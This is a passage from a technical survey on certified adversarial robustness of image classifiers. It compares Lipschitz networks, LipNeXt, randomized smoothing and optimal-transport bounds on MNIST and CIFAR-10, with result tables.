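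The next table gives certified accuracy for the largest and longest-trained version of each network. LOT and GloroNet are Lipschitz networks for the L2 norm, tested at a radius of 36/255. SortNet and the L-infinity-distance network are for the L-infinity norm, tested at a radius of 8/255.

| Network | Real images only | 1 million generated | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
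| GloroNet | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |
| SortNet, no dropout | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| L-infinity-distance network | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |

All four networks improved, but nearly all the gain came from the first million images. The SortNet row overstates the gain because SortNet's result without generated images was better with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training to discourage memorisation. The improvement over the best published SortNet result was only 1.39 points.

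Longer training helped only when there were more images. Increasing the number of passes through the training data from 200 to 600 left the large LOT network's certified accuracy at about 64.5% when it was trained on real images, but raised it from 67.5% to 69.1% with five million generated ones. Altstidl and colleagues also found that networks gained more if they had a larger gap between training and test accuracy before the generated images were added. Both results fit the view that these networks lacked data.

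The gains are still much smaller than Prach and Lampert's rule would predict. Adding a million images to 50,000 doubles the data 4.4 times, which at five points per doubling would add 22 points. LOT gained 4.5 points, about what the rule predicts for one doubling of real photographs. Gains probably shrink as accuracy rises, and the networks may have been too small to use so many images. Prach and Lampert also saw diminishing returns when they added generated images without enlarging their networks.

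Another reason may be that a diffusion model trained on 50,000 photographs can recombine and vary what they show, but can't supply a breed of dog or a camera angle that none of them suggest. The lack of improvement beyond one million generated images therefore doesn't show that millions of new photographs would be equally unhelpful.

Hu and colleagues obtained a larger gain with better-selected images. They generated images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, scored them with a separate classifier and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. They also added eight large fully connected layers to their network. Its certified accuracy was 78.1% at 36/255, compared with 70.0% for their earlier design, which also used generated images, but from an older diffusion model. The classifier that selected the images had been pre-trained on 940 million images, so some information from outside CIFAR-10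 may have entered the training set.

### LipNeXt and larger networks

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm. Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from growing larger, partly because keeping the weights orthogonal took so much computation. LipNeXt's training algorithm updates orthogonal matrices directly, multiplying each by a small rotation at every step. It approximates the rotation with a short series and removes the accumulated error after every pass through the data.

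LipNeXt also has no convolutions. It combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels one position up, down, left or right. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a convolution that acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

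The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with convolutions. All accuracies are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
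| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated training images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised certified accuracy by two points at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that an even larger network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. They attribute this to the small dataset causing robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones.

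With generated images in the training data, however, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii, although by less than one point at the two larger ones. Adding the images when training the 256-million-parameter network raised accuracy more, and the gain grew with the radius, from 6.0 points at 36/255 to 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. BRONet shows the same pattern.

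These certificates depend on precise arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that because LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, the validity of its limit depends on the precision of the whole process, including training. A related risk affects networks that estimate the limit by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early underestimates how much a layer can stretch its input, which makes the certified radius too large. Rounding errors are unlikely to explain differences of ten points between networks with and without generated images, but they make small differences between designs less reliable.

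### Weighing data against capacity

There are theoretical reasons to expect Lipschitz networks to need extra capacity. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) gives an example with two-dimensional data and a simple boundary that separates the classes robustly. A network with two hidden units can represent the boundary, but the Lipschitz certificate covered nearly all the points only after the number of units increased a hundredfold. Lipschitz certificates need scores that rise steadily with distance from the boundary, and producing those scores takes more units than representing the boundary.

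*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) adds that this capacity is hard to supply. Deep networks usually contain residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input, and a simple calculation greatly overestimates how much a block can stretch distances. Hu and colleagues also suspect that the looseness of each layer's bound multiplies with depth, leaving very deep networks too constrained to use their parameters.

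When networks train only on CIFAR-10's original images, the evidence suggests that the amount of data limits certified accuracy more than network capacity does. Prach and Lampert's networks fitted the training set robustly, and enlarging LipNeXt eventually lowered its certified accuracy. Neither result would be expected if capacity were the only limit. With generated images added, both limits seem to matter. After the first million generated images, adding more barely improved the fixed-size networks of Altstidl and colleagues, while LipNeXt still improved when it doubled in size.

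LipNeXt's results on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs, fit the same explanation. On a subset of 400 classes, and apparently without generated images, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening it from 8 to 64 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, but going to 128 blocks didn't raise it further. A larger network can therefore help considerably when it has many real images to train on. But these comparisons don't vary the number of images, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining error more photographs would remove.

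Neither generated images nor larger networks have raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the level reached on MNIST. LipNeXt, with 512 million parameters and generated training images, certified 68.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 radius of 72/255, or 0.282. The much simpler fully connected MNIST network from the floating-point study certified 95.40%, almost 27 points more, at the slightly larger radius of 0.3.

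## Randomized smoothing and the number of pixels

Interval-trained and Lipschitz networks obtain their certificates by restricting the network, which could reduce accuracy more on photographs than on digits. Randomized smoothing needs no such restriction, because Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that its certificate applies to any classifier. If these restrictions were the main cause of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, smoothing should largely close it.

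### From a vote to a radius

The method starts with an ordinary network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier gives the base classifier's most common answer on noisy copies of the image. The noise for each pixel value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Certifying an image takes four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
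2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that answer.
3. Calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that answer, using a method that overstates the probability at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above 1/2, issue a certificate for the L2 radius R below. Otherwise, abstain.

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 84.1% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1.

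Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as "cat". The lower bound p is then 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145.

This is valid because it holds even in the worst case. Of all the classifiers that answer "cat" on 98.9% of noisy copies, the most easily fooled has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, 2.29 standard deviations from the image. Moving the image by a distance r brings the centre of the noise r/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so "cat" keeps its majority until r reaches 2.29σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from vote shares alone. A particular smoothed classifier may still be more robust than its certificate guarantees, and they constructed one that never changes its answer even though its certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

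The next table gives the radius for other vote counts when σ is 0.5.

| Votes out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.8σ, because 100,000 votes are too few to rule out a very small share of wrong answers. Ten times as many votes would raise this limit to only about 4.35σ. Collecting the votes already takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for the test set, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

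More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but makes images harder to recognise, even for base classifiers trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 77% at σ = 0.25 and 47% at σ = 1. Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 42% and 34% respectively, but only the classifier with σ = 1 could certify anything at a radius of 1.

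Smoothing seems to benefit from its freedom from restrictions. With the same small residual network as its base classifier, it certified more CIFAR-10 images than the convex outer polytope method at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the polytope method's training, which left many of the network's weights at exactly zero.

### The two datasets under the same noise

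Later methods train the base classifier to give more consistent predictions under noise. *SmoothMix* (2021), for example, trains on blends of clean images and adversarial ones. Another approach puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier to estimate the noise and subtract it. The certificate still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier.

The denoiser's estimate is never exact, so the classifier receives slightly distorted images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that led to especially harmful distortions and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares this method with SmoothMix at the same noise levels and L2 radii. The SmoothMix results for CIFAR-10 come from Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified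 Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, and the rest come from Hedayatnia and colleagues. All figures are percentages of test images.

| σ | Method | Dataset | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | SmoothMix | MNIST | 98.8 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| 0.5 | SmoothMix | CIFAR-10 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | Denoising | MNIST | 96.0 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 87.2 |
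| 0.5 | Denoising | CIFAR-10 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 32.0 |
| 1.0 | SmoothMix | MNIST | 95.5 | 90.5 | 80.6 | 64.3 |
| 1.0 | SmoothMix | CIFAR-10 | 42.4 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 23.9 |
| 1.0 | Denoising | MNIST | 95.2 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 |
| 1.0 | Denoising | CIFAR-10 | 60.0 | 49.0 | 42.2 | 36.0 |

With randomized smoothing, certified accuracy is still much lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1, the gap is 55 points with SmoothMix and 46 points with denoising. Much of this gap exists before any perturbation, since clean accuracy is 38 points lower with SmoothMix and 21 points lower with denoising.

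The gap is probably due to contrast. Noise with σ = 0.5 is half the difference between black and white in an MNIST digit, but about twice the standard deviation of CIFAR-10's pixel values. It can hide the shading that distinguishes a cat from a dog while leaving a white stroke visible. Network size doesn't explain the gap, because Hedayatnia and colleagues used a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and the smaller LeNet for MNIST.

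Better training also helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. At the same noise level and radius, an off-the-shelf classifier behind the denoiser certified 23.0% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen denoised images raised this to 42.8%, and the search for harmful noise raised it to 46.6%. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 90.4%, 91.2% and 92.8%.

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images per dataset, so their CIFAR-10 figures have a margin of error of about four points. They also used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest radius they could certify to 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. The 0% they report at a radius of 1.75 on both datasets is therefore due to the number of copies, not a sudden loss of robustness.

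Smoothing can still outperform Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 at larger L2 radii. The denoising method reached 62.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt's best result was 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). The results aren't equivalent, because LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and cover the full test set. But the comparison suggests that CIFAR-10 photographs allow more robustness than Lipschitz networks have achieved.

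### Why the average certified radius misleads

Papers on smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean radius over all test images, counting as zero any image the classifier gets wrong or can't certify. Sun and colleagues proved that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and every vote on those images is unanimous, so its ACR keeps rising as more noisy copies of each image are sampled.

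They give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other answers correctly on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, same answer always | ACR, 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, although both classifiers stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier has the higher average.

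This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on an image the classifier previously misclassified. Some methods explicitly aim for this gain. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) attributes its higher ACR partly to larger radii on high-confidence images.

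Sun and colleagues then deliberately raised ACR by neglecting hard images. At σ = 1, they discarded 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images partway through training and concentrated on the easiest of the rest. ACR rose from 0.534 with plain noise training to 0.844, higher than any of the established methods they tested. Clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.0%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 fell from 44.1% to 39.4%. Certified accuracy improved at larger radii, from 23.8% to 31.1% at a radius of 1, so the higher ACR reflected a real gain on some images that outweighed a loss on others.

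ACR is an especially poor basis for comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, SmoothMix has an ACR of 0.933 on MNIST, about 98% of the maximum that 100,000 copies allow. That score depends mostly on the noise level and the number of copies, so it would be the same even if the digits were robust at much larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the ACR is 0.543, or 57% of the maximum, and the gap reflects failures. Sun and colleagues recommend either comparing certified accuracy at each radius with the best noise level for that radius or reporting the whole distribution of p.

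### From L2 to L-infinity

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an L2 radius, while most of the MNIST results for interval-trained networks use the L-infinity norm. For an image with d input values, the L2 size of a perturbation is at most √d times its L-infinity size, so an L2 certificate of radius R guarantees an L-infinity radius of R/√d. √d is 28 for MNIST and 55.4 for CIFAR-10.

For each standard L-infinity radius, the table gives the L2 radius it requires and the lowest noise level at which 100,000 unanimous votes would certify that L2 radius. The last column gives how many pixel values an attacker with that L2 radius could switch from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

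| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Required L2 radius | Lowest σ | Values the attacker could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.80 | 0.73 | 7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.40 | 2.20 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 3 |

An MNIST certificate at 0.3 would need noise more than twice as strong as the contrast between black and white, and the base classifier would have to classify every noisy copy correctly. No L2 method could certify many digits at the required L2 radius, because an attacker could switch 70 pixels, enough to erase all of the roughly 63 pixels per image (8%) that are close to white.

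Interval training avoids this problem by working with the L-infinity limit directly, and it certified almost 94% of the digits at 0.3. Even with the strongest noise in the comparison, σ = 1, smoothing could certify an L-infinity radius of at most 3.8/28, or about 0.14. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified at most 82.6% of the digits at an L2 radius of 2.25, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.08, whereas Mao and colleagues certified 98.52% at 0.1.

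On CIFAR-10, the conversion lowers certified accuracy much less. With σ = 1, the denoising method certified 32.0% of the photographs at an L2 radius of 1.75, which is enough to cover an L∞ radius of 8/255. It certified 62.8% at an L2 radius of 0.5, which covers 2/255. The best CTBENCH networks certified 35.41% at 8/255 and 64.41% at 2/255. The denoising method came within four percentage points of both results, although it was designed for the L2 norm, and the small test sample could account for the differences. Its results are also far better than the earlier ones for adaptive smoothing.

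We can use these figures to estimate how much the larger dimension of CIFAR-10 matters to smoothing. An MNIST certificate needs an L2 radius of only 0.88 to cover an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The denoising method certified at least 92.8% of the digits at that L2 radius, so its gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 61 points, close to the 63 points in CTBENCH.

If CIFAR-10 also needed an L2 radius of only 0.88, the same method would certify between 46.6% of the photographs, its result at radius 1, and 54.6%, its result at radius 0.75. The larger √d in the conversion therefore accounts for roughly 15 to 23 of the 61 points, and the other 38 or more remain when both datasets have the same L2 radius.

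### What the impossibility results prove

Dividing by √d is a crude conversion, but three theoretical results from 2020 limit how much noise of a different shape can improve L-infinity certificates.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify L-infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered norms that lie between L2 and L-infinity. The Lp norm is (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which is the L2 norm at p = 2 and approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows. They proved that if some noise certifies a radius ε for every possible base classifier, and p is above 2, then for 99% of the pixels the average squared noise must be at least

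constant × d^(1 − 2/p) × ε² × (1 − δ)/δ²

where δ is the winning class's lead over the runner-up. For L-infinity, the typical noise per pixel must therefore grow in proportion to ε√d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in large enough images the noise would overwhelm the content.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar and colleagues studied noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution. They proved that for Lp norms with p above 2, the certified radius from any such noise scales with d essentially no better than the radius from Gaussian noise, which is the L2 radius divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p). Noise drawn uniformly from an L1 ball isn't independent between pixels, and the limit on its certified radius is even tighter.

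Yang and colleagues studied certificates that use only the vote shares, as Cohen and colleagues' formula does. According to the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), the largest radius such certificates can reach is on the order of min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). (The survey prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would remove the limit for L-infinity.) The limit doesn't depend on d for L2, but for L-infinity it falls as 1/√d, so it halves from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

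With Gaussian noise, one upper bound on the L2 radius stays about the same as the number of pixels grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a proof that the L2 radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. The radius of that ball is about σ√d, since each of the image's d values adds about σ² to the squared length. The two factors of √d cancel, which leaves a limit of about 5σ. With 100,000 copies, the sampling limit of 3.8σ is lower.

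These results leave open whether large images can be classified robustly. Blum and colleagues require the noise to work for every base classifier, even badly behaved ones, and the limit of Yang and colleagues applies only to certificates based on vote shares alone. A certificate that uses more information can exceed that limit. The survey mentions double sampling, which also counts votes under a second kind of noise. On MNIST, interval bounds, which use the network's weights, exceed what smoothing can certify.

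The results also can't explain why certified robustness is harder to obtain on CIFAR-10 at the conventional radii. In all three, the difficulty for L-infinity depends on ε√d, which is 8.4 for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. By that measure, the MNIST task is almost five times harder.

### Larger images can tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues had already answered part of the objection about dimension by averaging 2-by-2 blocks of pixels, the same step that makes enlarged digits no harder to classify robustly. The average of four independent noise values has half the standard deviation of each value. A base classifier that averages each block first can therefore tolerate noise of 2σ on the enlarged image as well as the original classifier tolerates σ on the small one, so the certified L2 radius doubles.

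If σ = 0.5 gives an MNIST digit an L2 certificate of 1.4, σ = 1 gives the same digit enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels a certificate of 2.8, and both convert to an L-infinity radius of 0.05. To keep that radius, the noise has to grow in proportion to √d, as Blum and colleagues proved, but the enlarged image can withstand noise that is larger by exactly the same factor. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) likewise notes that pooling neighbouring pixels can recover the factor that smoothing loses in high dimensions.

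Real photographs gain less, because their extra pixels aren't just copies. But large images aren't necessarily harder to certify in the L2 norm. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1, compared with 22% on CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet images had 49 times as many values and 1,000 classes instead of ten. ImageNet's much larger training set may have helped. The order reverses in the L-infinity norm, because the same L2 radius converts to 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.7/255 on ImageNet.

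Extra pixel values therefore make smoothing harder only if the classifier can't tolerate correspondingly more noise. A CIFAR-10 classifier would need to tolerate about twice as much noise as an MNIST classifier to make up for the larger √d, but it tolerates far less. With SmoothMix, clean accuracy is 77.1% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, compared with 95.5% on MNIST at σ = 1.00.

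## How far apart the classes are and how much robustness that allows

If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog differed by less than twice the perturbation radius, an attacker could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could label both correctly. If CIFAR-10 contained enough such pairs, no network could reach high certified accuracy on it, however many images it trained on. Researchers have tested whether this is the case by measuring distances between images and by estimating the best robust accuracy any classifier could reach.

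### Distances between images of different classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied smoothing.) The table compares the smallest of these distances with twice the usual radii.

| Dataset and radius | Twice the radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ twice the radius |
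|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.016 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture.

The classes are far enough apart for robustness at the usual radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes allows a radius of up to 0.106, or 27/255. On MNIST the limit is about 0.37, so at a radius of 0.4, which some researchers have used for certificates, an attacker can make at least one pair of different training digits identical. Relative to the usual radius, the limit on CIFAR-10 is almost three times as large as on MNIST.

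Ranking the datasets by the distance between their classes gives the wrong order for certified robustness. SVHN's classes are closer together than CIFAR-10's, yet Gowal and colleagues certified more of its images, at a slightly larger radius. Ding and colleagues built versions of MNIST with equal class distances, but models trained on them had very different adversarial accuracies.

The L-infinity distance is a poor guide because it depends only on the value that differs most. Two photographs are within 0.212 of each other only if each of their 3,072 values differs by at most 54 brightness steps, which is unlikely unless one is nearly a copy of the other. Even photographs of the same class are usually far apart.

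The classes are also farther apart on CIFAR-10 in L2 distance, which takes every value into account. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) calculated the average L2 distance from the training images of each class to their nearest neighbours in other classes. Averaged over the ten classes, it is 6.0 on MNIST and 9.5 on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference arises because CIFAR-10 images have more values. Spread evenly over an image, these distances amount to 0.21 per value on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

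### A perfect classifier for separated images

Yang and colleagues proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest image of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance.

A training photograph of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 0.212 from every other class. A perturbation of 8/255 (0.031) changes each distance by at most 0.031. The perturbed photograph is therefore at most 0.031 from the cat class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class still labels it "cat".

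This argument is also a certificate, as in a Lipschitz network, because the distances can't change faster than the input does. So separation shows that a provably robust classifier exists for these images. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

Finding a classifier that works on new photographs is another matter. For a new image, the certified radius is

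(distance to the nearest other class − distance to the nearest image of its own class) / 2

and the second distance is no longer zero. If a new cat is 0.55 from the nearest training cat and 0.50 from the nearest training dog, the classifier calls it a dog. The measured minimum of 0.220 between test images and other classes doesn't prevent this, because the nearest image of the right class may be further away still.

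Separation also doesn't require the labels to follow a pattern. If all the images in a sample are more than twice the radius apart, a perfect robust classifier exists for that sample even if the labels are random. But nobody could learn from randomly labeled images how to classify new ones, as in Prach and Lampert's construction.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers a whole population of images, but they measured only samples. Some images from different classes may lie closer together than any pair in CIFAR-10, but be too rare to appear in it. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy aren't inherently in conflict on these datasets, and that the training methods cause the conflict seen in practice. An earlier theoretical example shows an inherent conflict, but its classes overlap, and it requires a perturbation at least as large as the distance between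 the class averages.

Their experiments support the view that the difficulty lies in learning. With PGD training, they found the same robust generalization gap as Schmidt and colleagues. The gap was almost 50 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 1.9 points on MNIST at 0.1.

Dropout reduced this gap on CIFAR-10 from 42.7 to 26.5 points when used with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output. Only 3.7 points of that reduction came from better results on the test images, and the rest came from worse results on the training images.

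### Variation within a class

A distance-based classifier works if images of the same class are close together compared with images of different classes. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses "misalignment" for cases where an image is closer to an image from another class than to its own class. It points out that classes can be separated and still misaligned, because separation only guarantees a minimum distance between classes.

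Misalignment is uncommon on MNIST, as the low error rates of nearest-neighbour classifiers show. Centring and resizing the digits removed much of the variation that would otherwise separate two images of a 7.

CIFAR-10 has no such standardisation. If a white aeroplane moves a few pixels across a blue sky, the values along its edges change by far more than 8/255, but the class stays the same. Changing the background can alter most of the image. A robust classifier has to ignore these large differences while responding to the smaller ones that distinguish a cat from a dog.

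Pixel distance seems to have little to do with what a photograph shows, judging by the classes Dai and colleagues found closest. They calculated the lowest possible error under attack for every pair of classes. On MNIST the hardest pairs were 4 and 9, and 7 and 9, which also look alike to people. On CIFAR-10 the hardest pair was birds and deer, followed by birds and frogs, and frogs and deer, rather than cats and dogs. This is probably because animals photographed outdoors share plain or greenish backgrounds, which fill much of the frame.

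Haldar and colleagues' estimates of intrinsic dimension give conflicting results on whether CIFAR-10 or MNIST varies more. Neither dimension nor distance shows how the variation relates to the labels.

### Matching images that an attacker can make identical

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) estimates an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier by counting conflicts between images. Two images of different classes conflict if they are no more than twice the perturbation radius apart. A classifier can be robust on at most one image in each conflicting pair.

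One image may conflict with many others, so the number of conflicts would overstate the errors. Bhagoji and colleagues instead form as many pairs as possible without using any image twice. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For two classes of equal size, the result is exact:

lowest possible error = number of pairs / total number of images

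If two classes have 2,000 images each and the attacker can form 400 pairs, every classifier is wrong on at least 400 of the 4,000 images, or 10%, and some classifier is wrong on exactly 400.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, using 3s and 7s on MNIST and cats and horses (classes 3 and 7 in the usual numbering) on CIFAR-10. Under the L-infinity norm, the lowest possible error on MNIST was zero at every radius they tested below 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it was zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual radius of 8/255.

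Under the L2 norm, reducing the best classifier to guessing required a much larger attack radius on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. But PGD training stopped working beyond a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST, even though the network could tell the two CIFAR-10 classes apart with 97% accuracy on unattacked images.

With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images conflict isn't enough to calculate the best possible accuracy. Suppose an attacker can turn any two of three images, each from a different class, into the same picture, but not all three. A classifier that guesses between the two possible classes is right half the time. If the attacker can turn all three into the same picture, the best possible accuracy is one third. Dai and colleagues therefore recorded conflicts among larger groups of images and calculated the optimum with linear programming.

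The full calculation for ten classes required too much computation, so Dai and colleagues calculated a lower and an upper limit on the optimal error. The two limits nearly coincided at the radii used in practice, and accounting for groups of three or four images hardly changed the result. The table compares the optimum with the best certified networks they found on a public leaderboard.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Error of the best certified network | Lowest possible error on the training images |
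|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | about 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

Dai and colleagues give 0 for all four cases, but their detailed results for the digits 1, 4 and 7 list 0.45% at a radius of 2. The denoising method of Hedayatnia and colleagues has since reduced the certified error, but it is still far from zero, at about 13% on MNIST at a radius of 1.5 and 53% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0.

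The main weakness of these bounds is that they describe a finite set of images. Adding images can create new conflicts but never removes any, so a small sample tends to underestimate the lowest possible error. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a radius of 3, that error was 8.8% with 1,000 training images per class and 11.0% with the full training set. The bounds also assume that the classifier is chosen with every image and label known in advance.

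*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) tries to correct for the finite sample. It calculates bounds for classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs on CIFAR-10, and then replaces each image with a Gaussian distribution centred on it. These distributions overlap, so the lowest possible error rises. But the result depends on how wide the Gaussians are, and adding random noise to a photograph doesn't produce the other photographs that someone might have taken.

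### Ceilings for classifiers that make some errors

Another approach assumes that every realistic classifier makes at least a few errors on unaltered images, then asks how many images lie close to those errors. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) applies the idea to image datasets. If a classifier is wrong on a share α of images, those images form an error region, and an attacker succeeds on every image within a distance ε of it. The smallest share that any region of size α can have within its reach gives the ceiling:

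highest possible robust accuracy = 1 − smallest share of images inside or within ε of a region of size α

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refines the estimate by looking for regions with a flat boundary. The ceiling depends strongly on the distribution, as a calculation with bell-curve data shows. Suppose α is 5% and the L2 radius is 36/255 (0.141). If the images varied equally in every direction, with CIFAR-10's standard deviation of 0.25 per value, the best flat boundary would put 14% of them in the error region or within that radius of it, so the ceiling would be 86%.

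But according to Prach and Lampert's figures, the 16 strongest components of CIFAR-10 have a typical standard deviation of about 2.9. If the boundary lies across one of those directions, only about 5.5% of images are within a step of 0.141 of it, and the ceiling rises to 94.5%.

Measurements on real datasets support the same conclusion. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* reports that, in most settings, the best models of the time had much higher robust error than the minimum implied by concentration of measure.

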